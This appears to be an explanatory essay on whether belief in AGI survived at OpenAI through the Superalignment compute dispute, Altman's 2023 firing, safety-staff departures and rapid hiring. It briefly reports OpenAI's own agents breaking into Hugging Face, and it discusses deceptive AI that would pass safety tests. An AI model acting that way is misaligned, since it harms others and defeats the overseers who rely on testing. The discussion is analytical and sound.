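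But Hao's judgement leaves out at least one decision that went beyond style. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude, its chatbot, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. By its own account, it wanted more time for safety testing and did not want to set off a race. Altman had written in 2015 that somebody would go ahead anyway, and OpenAI did so when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

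## What did the crisis of 2023 and the departures of 2024 show?

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when Amodei's group left, and kept working mainly on making its models more capable. By mid-2023, according to Hao's "Empire of AI", he was spending half his time on making them safe. Chanting about AGI at a party was easy, but over the next eighteen months OpenAI's leaders had to decide how many chips to devote to acting on their belief in it, and some staff had to decide whether to give up their jobs and shares.

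### What the Superalignment team received

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, a researcher who had come from DeepMind. The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that it had no way of controlling one. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that time. (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

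Developers mostly aligned their models by having people judge the answers, but people can't judge the work of a system far cleverer than they are. The team had no superintelligence to practise on, so it used a weak model in place of the human. In an experiment it published in December 2023, it trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then did about as well as a model of the GPT-3.5 generation, so it must have used some of its own knowledge rather than simply copying the weaker model. It was still well short of its normal ability, and the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment also didn't address deception, the problem that Sutskever's effigy stood for, because nothing suggested that GPT-4 was trying to deceive anyone.

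The team wanted to do more ambitious work but couldn't get the chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quoted half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to the promised share. The team had an ordinary budget that the company reviewed every quarter, and when it asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

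One source said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. Even a promise kept in full might have looked small, because OpenAI had defined the amount by the hardware it had secured by July 2023 and it was buying much more. If the team had got 5% of the July hardware each year and OpenAI's total had doubled in the first year, the team would then have had 2.5% of the company's computing. On the reading that left most of the chips to the fourth year, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024, but that month it dissolved the team, which had about 25 members left.

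Five of the sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for chips. One said the shortage had been there from the start, which would be worse for the company, because in the summer of 2023 Sutskever was still chief scientist, sat on the board and led the team.

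Leaders who expected superintelligence by about 2030, and who had said publicly that they couldn't control it, had a strong reason to support this research. They may not have believed their own announcement, or they may have believed it but thought, in line with the argument for racing, that the chips would do more good in the next model or in ChatGPT, which brought in money for more chips. Nobody has published the allocations and OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, so the shortfall is known from anonymous staff and from Leike, who said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

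### Why the board fired Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The four were Sutskever, Helen Toner of the Georgetown research centre CSET, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In their public statement, they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. None of the reasons they gave concerned AGI.

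Hao later reported a motive that did involve AGI. In an Atlantic article that Fortune (2025) quotes, she wrote that Sutskever had said he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati told staff the same year that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Sutskever's remark makes sense only if he expected the head of one company to control AGI. The founders had quarrelled over shares in 2017 because they expected the same thing.

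However, most of what is public about Sutskever's case against Altman concerns office politics. He testified about it under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains part of his testimony. The independent directors had asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In one example, Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, from before the 2020 departures, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman would neither accept nor reject these conditions. Sutskever thought they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them.

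So he was not an ally of the people who founded Anthropic, yet his complaint was much the same as Amodei's in the notes that The New Yorker reported on in April 2026. Toner gave a similar reason in court testimony that Fortune (2026) reported. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight.

The timing also supports this. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, since about the time of the effigy and the release of ChatGPT. He told the lawyers that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of board departures in 2023. The firing can therefore be explained without the theory, popular that week, that a research breakthrough called Q* had frightened the directors. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for less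 than three days after the firing, wrote on X that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board reached a similar conclusion in March 2024 and blamed a breakdown of trust.

Some of the complaints about Altman's honesty also concerned safety. OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about that board, in a dispute over the model GPT-4 Turbo. Such a lie would matter if the next model might be an AGI. But under questioning Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots, and he had not thought to check with the other people he named. He said the experience had taught him "the critical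 importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony supports part of the memo. She told the court that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Altman denied the charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and attributed the dispute to misunderstandings.

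The directors most likely fired Altman because they thought he misled them, and at least some of them found this intolerable in a man who might soon control an AGI. The board of an ordinary software company, given the same memo, could have hired him a coach or asked for better evidence. McCauley testified to "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told the directors, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The trial may make AGI look less important than it was to the directors, because the judge warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC News).

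By the time of his deposition, Sutskever no longer seemed to expect that anyone much better would end up in charge of AGI. He said the person in charge would most likely be somebody "very good with the way of power", and that the choice would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it very hard for a saint to get there, though worth trying.

### An offer from Anthropic

The weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but saw practical obstacles, and the talks ended within days.

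On paper, this was the closest OpenAI has come to the situation in the stop-and-assist clause, although nobody had shown that Anthropic was about to build AGI. A director who put safe AGI above the company might still have been tempted. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, and when a lawyer asked why, he answered, "I just didn't want to." He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

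The directors weren't a united safety faction either. A month before the firing, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

### The employees' letter

The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner said it would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it even more bluntly than that.

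The Charter supported her answer, since it allows for someone else to fulfil the mission. A nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, so they have to be able to imagine that purpose surviving without the organisation. But her answer had a practical weakness, because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. If the staff had gone, the same people would have continued the same work at an ordinary company with no Charter or nonprofit board.

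The staff did not make that argument. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed their letter to the board in full on Monday, November 20, when nearly 500 people had signed. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or about 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company", had never produced written evidence for their allegations and had negotiated in bad faith. They quoted Toner's remark in their list of things the board had done wrong, without explaining why it was mistaken, and wrote in the next sentence that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

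The word "mission" appears four times in the letter, and "AGI" does not appear. The signatories wrote as if damage to the company were damage to the mission and vice versa, which is the assumption Toner was questioning. They also threatened to move to Microsoft, which did not have the structure that was supposed to protect the mission. They seem to have thought the mission depended on a group of colleagues, who could take it with them, since people who thought it depended on that structure would have had trouble making this threat.

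Sutskever signed as well, three days after voting to fire Altman. He wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, and CTech quoted him as saying at the trial, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." The lawyers also asked him about Toner's remark. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. His answer shows that he set a high bar for destroying the company. It is consistent with his effigy, which represented a deceptive AGI, because he faced no such AGI in November 2023. He distrusted Altman with control of AGI enough to vote to fire him, but not enough to risk the company. In May 2026 he told the jury that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as ABC7 News reported, and Toner could have used the same sentence to defend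 her remark.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Some employees signed the letter out of loyalty. They had worked with Altman and Brockman for years, had heard no specific allegation against them, and had just watched the board replace an interim chief executive after two days. Many employees posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and one researcher wrote there that everyone at OpenAI was united, according to The Guardian.

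They also had money at stake. Bloomberg had reported in October that OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and a company without its staff would have been worth a small fraction of that. Signing could therefore protect both the value of their shares and their workplace. Business Insider reported that December that employees had felt pressured to sign and had not really wanted to work for Microsoft. If so, the threat was partly a bluff, and they gave up little by signing as long as it worked.

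A third group, perhaps a large one, may have thought that the board was the real danger to the mission. If AGI was near and OpenAI was the most careful company working on it, then four directors who would not explain themselves were about to hand the work to somebody else. That position was coherent for a believer, but also convenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the following April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024) that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He therefore found it unsurprising that the companies had concluded that humanity would benefit if they won the race.

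The number of signatures doesn't show which motive mattered most, because friendship, money and this view of the mission were all reasons to sign. Nor do the 23 people who had not signed, since some of them were probably asleep, ill or on holiday. Sutskever's surprise is better evidence of how staff felt. The Wall Street Journal had written that he expected them to cheer the firing. He told the lawyers he had not expected cheers, but had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". Although he was their chief scientist and had spent years talking to them about AGI, he had not known how much they cared about who ran the company. He also said he had not been worried about his own shares, which were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

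Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience", The Mendocino Voice reported.

### Leike's posts

Sutskever never came back to work, and in May 2024 he resigned. In his farewell post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build an AGI that was safe and beneficial. In the deposition he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Both statements may be sincere, but by the time he made the first, he had written a 52-page document accusing OpenAI's chief executive of lying.

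Leike resigned the same week and was much more direct. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their core priorities for quite some time, until they reached "a breaking point", according to OODA Loop. He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a final post, quoted by Goldman (2024), he told OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing." He believed they could "ship" the cultural change needed, using the industry's word for releasing a product.

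Leike used Sutskever's slogan as a criticism when he told OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI." He evidently thought that many of them did not take AGI seriously enough, and that a stronger belief in it would make the company more careful.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". According to Kahn, they then described an approach that relied much more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop". There is a good argument for this, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist, and researchers who worked on AGI safety had already produced some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots. But the approach is weak against a deceptive model like the one the effigy stood for, which would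 pass the tests.

### How many left, and why

Kokotajlo told Goldman that he estimated nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024, leaving about 16. Those named in the article as having left included Collin Burns, who had led the experiment with the weak teacher, Jeffrey Wu, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

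Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's count, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. OpenAI moved some people to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Researchers with such skills also had excellent offers elsewhere, so some would have left even if they were happy at OpenAI. Kokotajlo admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, but he suspected that those who left shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. Schulman gave a different reason when he left for Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in the subject.

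Leavers may also have kept quiet because of their contracts. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares that people had already earned if they criticised the company or refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and had never used it, and the company dropped it. A polite farewell before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that somebody was content. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and told The New York Times that he had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares, most of what he owned. Nobody gave up anything like as much by signing the employees' letter, and his refusal is the clearest case in these events of somebody at OpenAI putting belief ahead of money.

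He and other current and former staff then asked for a general right to do the same. In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. They wrote that AI could bring great benefits and also serious dangers, up to human extinction, and that the people best placed to see the dangers could not talk about them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, they wrote, because they covered illegal conduct and many of these risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public if those channels failed. They did not ask anyone to stop building AGI.

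OpenAI replied that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In August, its spokesperson gave Goldman the same words about the departures. Goldman noted that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, well-known researchers outside the company, considered AGI to be decades away and the focus on extinction overblown. On that view, the people who left were sincere but wrong, and OpenAI lost little of importance with them.

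Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had joined in 2018 and was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left on good terms, mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. Kokotajlo had also complained about limits on publishing, describing a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what researchers could publish.

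Brundage's AGI Readiness team ended when he left. Campbell had been on the team, where one of her concerns was a few companies holding too much of the world's AI capability. She could have looked for another job inside OpenAI, but saw none that would let her do the same work, and she testified that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI required huge amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", nearly the opposite of what Sutskever had told Musk in 2017.

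## Did the belief survive the arrival of thousands of product-focused employees?

Campbell also testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there, The Mendocino Voice reported. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023, when nearly all of them demanded Altman's return, to roughly 4,000 by 2026. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would make up less than a fifth of the staff, and the hundred or so people who worked there in March 2019 would make up about one in forty.

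So the belief could survive only if the newcomers adopted it too. The early staff thought that somebody could build AGI, that it might come soon and that it might be very dangerous, and many of them thought the company should base its daily work on these beliefs. A newcomer could easily accept the first two beliefs and rarely think about the others.

### The year the company tripled

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the software company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. His *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025), published three weeks after he left, is the fullest first-hand description of the company in this period. Willison (2025) found many details in it about OpenAI's culture that he had not seen elsewhere. French-Owen wrote under his own name, reported no quarrel with anyone, said he might go back one day, and called the essay a "little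 window" into a big place.

When he arrived, OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was already in the top 30% by length of service. On those figures, about 2,100 of them had joined after him.

By the same figures, roughly one in ten of the old staff had left, if about 900 of the original thousand or so were still there. Hiring therefore explains nearly all of the change, because the old staff would have shrunk to about a third of the company even if nobody had resigned. French-Owen was probably rounding, though, and if he was in the top 25%, about a quarter of the old staff had left. Both proportions are much lower than among the people who worked on AGI safety, nearly half of whom had left by August 2024.

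Many of the 900 "longer-serving" employees were also fairly recent hires. OpenAI had only about 500 employees when Levy interviewed its executives in 2023, so at least 400 of the 900 had joined since then. Few of the 900 could have been at the holiday party where Sutskever led the chant.

French-Owen said OpenAI "started like Los Alamos", the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In his account, OpenAI's scientists then accidentally produced the most popular consumer app in history, and the company grew to want governments and large businesses as customers. He thought employees' goals differed greatly depending on their department and how long they had been there. The longer someone had worked at OpenAI, the more likely they were to see it as a research laboratory or as a nonprofit doing good. Researchers, product engineers and sales staff also planned different lengths of time ahead.

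In 2025 French-Owen described OpenAI as more serious than outsiders might expect. Trying to build AGI was one reason he gave, along with the hundreds of millions of people asking its product for things like medical advice and therapy, and the competition with Google, Meta and Anthropic. In 2019, by contrast, Brockman had explained almost everything about the company to Hao by reciting the Charter.

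People still worked very hard. French-Owen helped launch Codex, a tool that writes and edits code, which the team built in seven weeks. He stayed until 11 or midnight most nights and worked most weekends, and his newborn woke him at 5:30. Hao had described similar hours in 2019, when staff talked about AGI through their meals. The Codex team was working towards a launch date, and French-Owen was surprised that the company measured everything in "pro subs", or paying subscribers.

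He was also more positive about safety than OpenAI's critics. He wrote that many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation, help with biological weapons and attacks that trick a model into following an outsider's instructions. He saw less work on what he called theoretical risks, such as AI that seeks power or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Some people worked on these, but he wrote that they were "not the focus".

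Sutskever burned the effigy because of a theoretical risk in this sense. French-Owen's description fits the approach that Altman and Brockman defended after Leike resigned. But French-Owen worked on a product and noted that most of the safety work was unpublished, so he may have missed some of it. A focus on practical risks also does not show that staff thought AGI was far off, because a company with hundreds of millions of users has to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm whenever it expects AGI to arrive.

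French-Owen admired OpenAI most for giving everyone access to its best models, even people who had not logged in. The Charter's first principle promises to spread the benefits of AGI, and he saw the free chatbot as evidence that OpenAI was already spreading the benefits of AI. Reading the mission this way makes it easier for employees to share, since an engineer can help fulfil it this week without having an opinion on when AGI will arrive. It also makes the mission less demanding, because any popular free product would count.

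He said he joined to learn how researchers trained the models and where their abilities were heading, to work with remarkable people, and to launch a great product. He did not list the mission, but he found it hard to imagine building anything as impactful as AGI, and described the path to it as a "three-horse race" between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He evidently took AGI seriously, though his account contains little of the founders' fear, expressed in their emails, about who would control it.

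### A clash of cultures, or an anchored company?

In May 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) suggested that some of OpenAI's troubles came from a clash of cultures. Hundreds of people had joined since the launch of ChatGPT, many from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from AI research or safety to join a noncommercial laboratory. That September, Fortune (2024) described a similar split between researchers still devoted to the original mission and colleagues who wanted to sell the technology quickly. By then only three of the eleven founders remained, and one of those, Brockman, was on sabbatical.

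Goldman offered the clash as a possible explanation and did not quote anyone from the sales or marketing teams. The departures she was writing about had more specific causes, such as the Superalignment team's missing chips and the exit agreements. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left that week, warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them, which is a different problem from the arrival of many salespeople. An analyst Goldman interviewed thought that some of OpenAI's problems were common in any start-up that grows so fast.

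Nineteen months later, Fidji Simo's *Joining OpenAI at 10* gave a very different description. Simo had joined four months earlier to run OpenAI's products, and wrote the post for the company's tenth anniversary in December 2025. She was most struck by how deeply the company had "stayed anchored" to research, safety and its long-term mission. She wrote that people inside OpenAI often talked about "feeling the AGI", and that outsiders could not understand the culture without understanding that drive.

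Simo was a senior executive writing publicly about her employer's birthday, so she would not have said that the mission had faded. But she made a specific claim about how people talked, which thousands of colleagues could have contradicted, and it shows that Sutskever's phrase was still in use at least a year and a half after he left. She used it to mean believing that AGI is possible, and worth building because intelligence has driven progress in science, medicine and the economy. Leike had used the same words in 2024 to ask for more seriousness. Simo discussed danger in a separate passage, as something that OpenAI manages by releasing its technology in stages and learning from how people use it.

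Simo also wrote that OpenAI treats successful products as steps towards AGI, and that staff often debate whether a product would distract from the mission even if it were very popular. This answers the worry about product-focused employees, since people who build products for the sake of AGI have not given up on it. But almost any product can count as a step towards AGI if it earns money for chips or teaches researchers something. Useful evidence would be a profitable product that OpenAI turned down because it wouldn't help reach AGI, and she gave no example.

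Her post and French-Owen's agree more than they seem to. Both describe a company where research ideas come from the bottom up and people take AGI for granted. He was struck by how much staff differed from one another, while she wrote about what they had in common.

### How a belief passes to new staff

Sociologists and management researchers have studied how organisations keep their cultures while the people in them change. In 1991, Harrison and Carroll published a mathematical model of the process in a paper called *Keeping the Faith*, and they later expanded it into a book. In the model, each employee has a level of commitment to the company's culture, and three processes change the average:

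- **Selection.** The company hires people who already share the culture to some degree.
- **Socialisation.** Managers and colleagues then pull the newcomers towards their own views.
- **Exit.** People leave, and those who fit badly are more likely to go.

Harrison and Carroll simulated how the average changed over time. In their model, a culture can settle at a steady level even though its members keep changing, because newcomers learn it about as fast as older members leave. Fast growth lowers the average because much of the staff is new. If growth then slows, the newcomers have time to catch up and the average recovers.

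Some invented numbers show how this might have worked at OpenAI. Suppose that in mid-2025, 90% of the longer-serving staff expected AGI soon and thought the company's work should revolve around it, and that 50% of the newcomers did. With 30% of the staff in the first group and 70% in the second, the average is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

If the thousand people at OpenAI a year earlier believed at the same rate as the longer-serving staff, about 900 of them, or 90%, were believers. Over the year, the proportion of believers would have fallen by almost a third, but their number would have doubled to about 1,860. OpenAI would have had more believers than ever and also far more non-believers, which is one way Simo and French-Owen could both be right.

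The result depends heavily on how many of the newcomers believed. If 70% did, the share of believers among all staff would be 76%, and if only 30% did, it would be 48%. The figure for the longer-serving staff may also be too high. Even in 2020, when OpenAI was much smaller and more selective, half the lab did not bet on AGI within 15 years. If only 60% of the longer-serving staff believed, the newcomers would have lowered the overall share only from 60% to 53%.

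The model can also be used to guess what happened next. If the newcomers closed half of the gap to 0.9 in their first full year, they would reach 0.7, and without more hiring the average would rise from 0.62 to 0.76. But OpenAI grew from about 3,000 people to roughly 4,000. If the extra thousand arrived at 0.5 and nobody left, the average would be about 0.70. On these assumptions, the belief was most diluted in mid-2025, when French-Owen left, and has been recovering since. If newcomers learned nothing from their colleagues, the average would have kept falling.

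In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison used a later version of the model, in which every member of an organisation can influence every other and the strength of each link changes with how alike the two people are. They found that a culture is more stable when people mainly influence others who joined at about the same time. At OpenAI, that could have preserved two sets of views at once, with the old staff keeping theirs while 2,100 newcomers learned mostly from each other. French-Owen's observation that outlook varied with length of service fits this, but he could have seen the same thing if newcomers were simply still learning.

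### What is known about the newcomers

OpenAI's early recruits gave up a lot of money to join, which AGI sceptics had little reason to do. That filter has mostly gone, because pay at the leading AI companies is now very high and OpenAI has reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. French-Owen noticed a steady flow of engineers from Meta and saw OpenAI starting to hire more of its senior leaders from outside. Engineers who built Instagram may believe in AGI, but OpenAI had a good reason to hire them either way.

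On the other hand, OpenAI had less need of a filter by 2024, when AGI was no longer a heretical goal. Engineers who joined after ChatGPT's release had used a machine that could write essays and code, and had read forecasts in which researchers expected AGI much sooner than before. They may therefore have arrived with fairly strong expectations of AGI without ever having had to defend that belief or give anything up for it, which makes it hard to know how firmly they held it.

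The evidence on socialisation is mixed. In 2019, nearly everyone worked in one office, ate together, voted on the date of AGI and had the Charter in their job descriptions. By 2025, almost all communication ran through Slack, permissions kept people out of some workspaces, and French-Owen could not tell people in detail what he was working on. That makes it harder for a newcomer to overhear why somebody on another team is worried. The Charter may also matter less. According to Tech Brew, insiders told The New Yorker that it no longer guided the company's behaviour. Their reasons for saying so differed, and many had fallen out with Altman, but nobody has reported a newcomer who learned the Charter as staff did in 2019.

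OpenAI has also lost people who could have passed on the belief. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), citing Wired, reported that Joshua Achiam was to leave in July 2026 after nearly nine years. He had helped form the mission alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026. He told staff that no single incident had caused his departure and that he would keep working on safe AI elsewhere.

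Departures like his work against Harrison and Carroll's usual pattern, in which people who don't share the culture are the most likely to leave, which strengthens it. Many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 were among the most convinced that AGI was near. In the invented example, losing a hundred longer-serving staff, nine in ten of them believers, would lower the average only from 0.62 to 0.61. Losing the person who runs the seminar, writes the internal essays and asks awkward questions in meetings could matter much more, because newcomers learn from people like that.

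Not every departure is about belief, however. French-Owen attributed about 70% of leaders' exits to the company's growth alone, because most leaders were doing a drastically different job from the one they had two or three years earlier. This is only his impression, but it is a reason to be careful with lists of departures. *OpenAI's Executive Exodus and the Organizational Cost of Safety Culture Failure* (2026), a post on a personal website, says that Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in 2026, including Simo, and treats this as a sign of a failing safety culture. The count would be the same if most of them had left because their jobs had changed.

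French-Owen, Simo, Goldman and the essayist Gwern, who wrote about OpenAI in 2024, all discussed its culture without citing a staff survey. The vote that Hao reported in 2020 is still the best available count, but it took place before almost all of today's employees arrived. A new vote would be far more useful if OpenAI published the results by department and year of joining. If people hired since 2024 gave nearly the same dates as the rest, the newcomers' figure in the example should go up.

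Newcomers who turned down more money from Meta or Google to work at OpenAI would also be showing the kind of commitment the 2016 recruits showed, although a few may only have expected OpenAI's shares to rise faster. If many left as soon as they could sell those shares, the estimate of how many believe in AGI should go down. Researchers have also used the language in employees' emails to measure how quickly newcomers adopt a company's culture. A similar study of OpenAI's Slack could show whether newcomers use words like "AGI" only in announcements or also when they argue about what to build.

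### Did OpenAI lose its drive?

In *Is OpenAI OK?*, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about scaling for years, worried less about newcomers' opinions than about the people they were replacing. He first asked the question in 2021, when the news about Anthropic's founders broke, and returned to it after Sutskever resigned in 2024.

He thought OpenAI succeeded around 2020 because it had "taste". It had much less money than Google's laboratories, but people such as Radford, Sutskever, Kaplan and Amodei bet on scaling just as it began to work. Most of them had since left. Those who stayed had seen the company threaten to take back former employees' shares, and he thought they would be afraid to speak up. He described the replacements for those who left as "careerists and spooks".

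Critics of AI safety often say that its methods make AI more capable. The best-known example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which safety researchers helped develop and which made ChatGPT useful enough to become popular. If so, Gwern argued, a company that drives away its safety researchers also loses some of its best sources of new capabilities. It will release products quickly for a few years and then miss the next big idea. Scaling no longer takes much genius, he wrote, so a company in decline could keep reporting better models and bigger revenues for a long time.

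That makes the argument difficult to test, because several good years for OpenAI fit it almost as well as several bad ones. Gwern recognised this and asked readers to judge each day's news by whether it fitted a healthy OpenAI or one that had "already died". He also listed signs to look for, such as a shrinking lead and talented people going to Anthropic, Google or Sutskever's company. His description of the replacements is the weakest part of the argument, because he named nobody and gave no figures, and French-Owen wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was "actually trying to do the right thing".

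Some later events count against Gwern's view. He had conceded that Q*, the research project at the centre of rumours during the 2023 crisis, might be great. It became o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A laboratory that had run out of ideas would not be expected to produce o1 or the perfect score in the programming final of September 2025, though the work behind o1 began before most of the departures.

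Other events count in his favour. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests in late 2025, and in December Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Two months later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected.

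Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this. He said long-term, foundational research still took up the majority of the company's computing and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Outsiders can't check that, and the two sides may be classifying the work differently. Chen might count training a larger language model as foundational research, while a colleague with an unrelated idea might count it as product development.

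The shift towards language models also doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders care less about AGI. Brockman has said that text models can lead all the way to AGI. If he is right, OpenAI should concentrate its chips on them, which will also benefit ChatGPT. Sutskever says the field needs new ideas, which would make that decision a serious mistake, but leaders could make it while believing in AGI as firmly as anyone did in 2017.

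Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, worked on Q* and o1, and became a vice president of research. He left because he wanted to do risky fundamental research, which he thought was no longer possible at a company that prioritized measures such as user growth. Asked about advertising on ChatGPT, he said, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." He also thought high pay discouraged risky research, because researchers didn't want to lose their jobs over an idea that might fail.

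According to The Decoder, Tworek no longer thinks that scaling up the training method behind the reasoning models will lead straight to AGI. He thinks AI will also have to learn continuously, as people do, and to understand more than text. He still expects AGI by 2029. He accused all the big laboratories of timidity, not just OpenAI, because he thought they were all improving the same technology. His case supports Gwern's complaint about originality, but it also shows that a researcher can lose faith in OpenAI's way of working and still believe in AGI.

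### A believer who arrived late

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there. He had therefore joined several months after ChatGPT came out, yet he described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which summarised TechCrunch's report on his essay in The Atlantic.

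Robinson complained that OpenAI was overconfident, not that it had stopped believing in AGI. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company's safety approach "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought this was natural in people who had succeeded through extreme confidence, but that the moment called for humility. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then fixing them guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. His example was the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

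Simo had praised the same method ten months earlier as a way to learn from real use and give society time to adapt. It has worked reasonably well for chatbots that say offensive things, because people notice the problem and the company fixes it. It works much worse for a system that hides what it is doing or causes serious damage the first time it fails.

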